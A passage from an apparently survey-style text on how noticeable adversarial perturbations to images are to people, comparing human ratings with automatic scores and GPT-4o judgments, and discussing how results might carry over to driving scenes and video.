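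The ratings of real images fell in the AdvPP and ACA groups, although the images came from the same collection. People took longer when the fakes were harder to spot, and they apparently became more suspicious of every image. A rating of "looks modified" thus depends partly on the other images in the session, and a study without real images as a control would not show this.

Fazlija and colleagues also ranked the attacks with eight automatic scores. NCF came first in the combined ranking, although people found it the easiest to spot, and AdvPP and ACA came last. The rank correlation with the human ranking works out at about −0.55 across the six attacks, so the reversal is only partial, although the paper describes it as almost the direct opposite.

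Part of the difference between the attacks' scores may also come from the number of images. The scores used only images that had fooled the classifier, about 2,700 for NCF and 240 for AdvPP. One of the scores is a Fréchet distance, a relative of FID that tends to be higher for small sets. It was 147 for NCF and 1,865 for AdvPP, and among the six attacks, apart from cAdv, those with fewer images always had a higher distance. A fair comparison would use the same number of images for each attack.

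TOPIQ, a neural-network measure that compares each image with its original, matched human ratings somewhat better, but its rank correlation with the mean ratings was only about 0.37. It gave nearly equal scores to AdvPP, the attack people found hardest to spot, and NCF, the one they found easiest.

Asking an AI model to rate up to 2,966 images costs about $5, while a human study costs about £215. GPT-4o flagged 89% to 95% of the images from four of the attacks. But it failed on AdvPP, the attack where a reliable judge would have been most useful. Its mean rating for the AdvPP images was positive, and it flagged only 29% of them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

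### From single photographs to street scenes

None of these six studies used perturbations made against object detectors. Five used attacks on image classifiers and one used face photographs. Their images mostly had a single main subject and measured, for example, 224 by 224 or 299 by 299 pixels. A driving image from KITTI is much larger and may show a dozen cars and pedestrians, with a road, buildings and sky behind them.

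These differences could make noise easier or harder to see. Noise is easier to see against smooth roads and clear skies. But if a large frame is displayed at the same size as a small photograph, each pixel is smaller and fine noise is harder to see. A viewer who has many objects to check also has less time for each region. Even in the one-second views in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, people only had to look for a difference.

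The location of a change probably also affects how easily people notice it, and an L2 norm doesn't account for location. Doan and colleagues perturbed only the right half of each image, which creates a boundary down the middle. The panda experiment suggests that such a boundary could make people notice a change they would miss if it covered the whole image, although that experiment used a uniform change instead of noise. LGP, Li and colleagues' method, concentrates its changes on the detected objects, where people are also likely to look. In the cat experiment, people noticed changes around the eyes at little more than half the strength they needed to notice scattered ones.

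All six studies used still images, and perturbations may be easier or harder to notice in video. If an attacker computes a new perturbation for every frame, the noise may flicker, which could reveal a pattern that is invisible in a still image. If the perturbation stays fixed while the scene moves behind it, it may look like dirt on the lens. But each frame is on screen for only a fraction of a second, and a driver or security guard isn't usually looking for noise.
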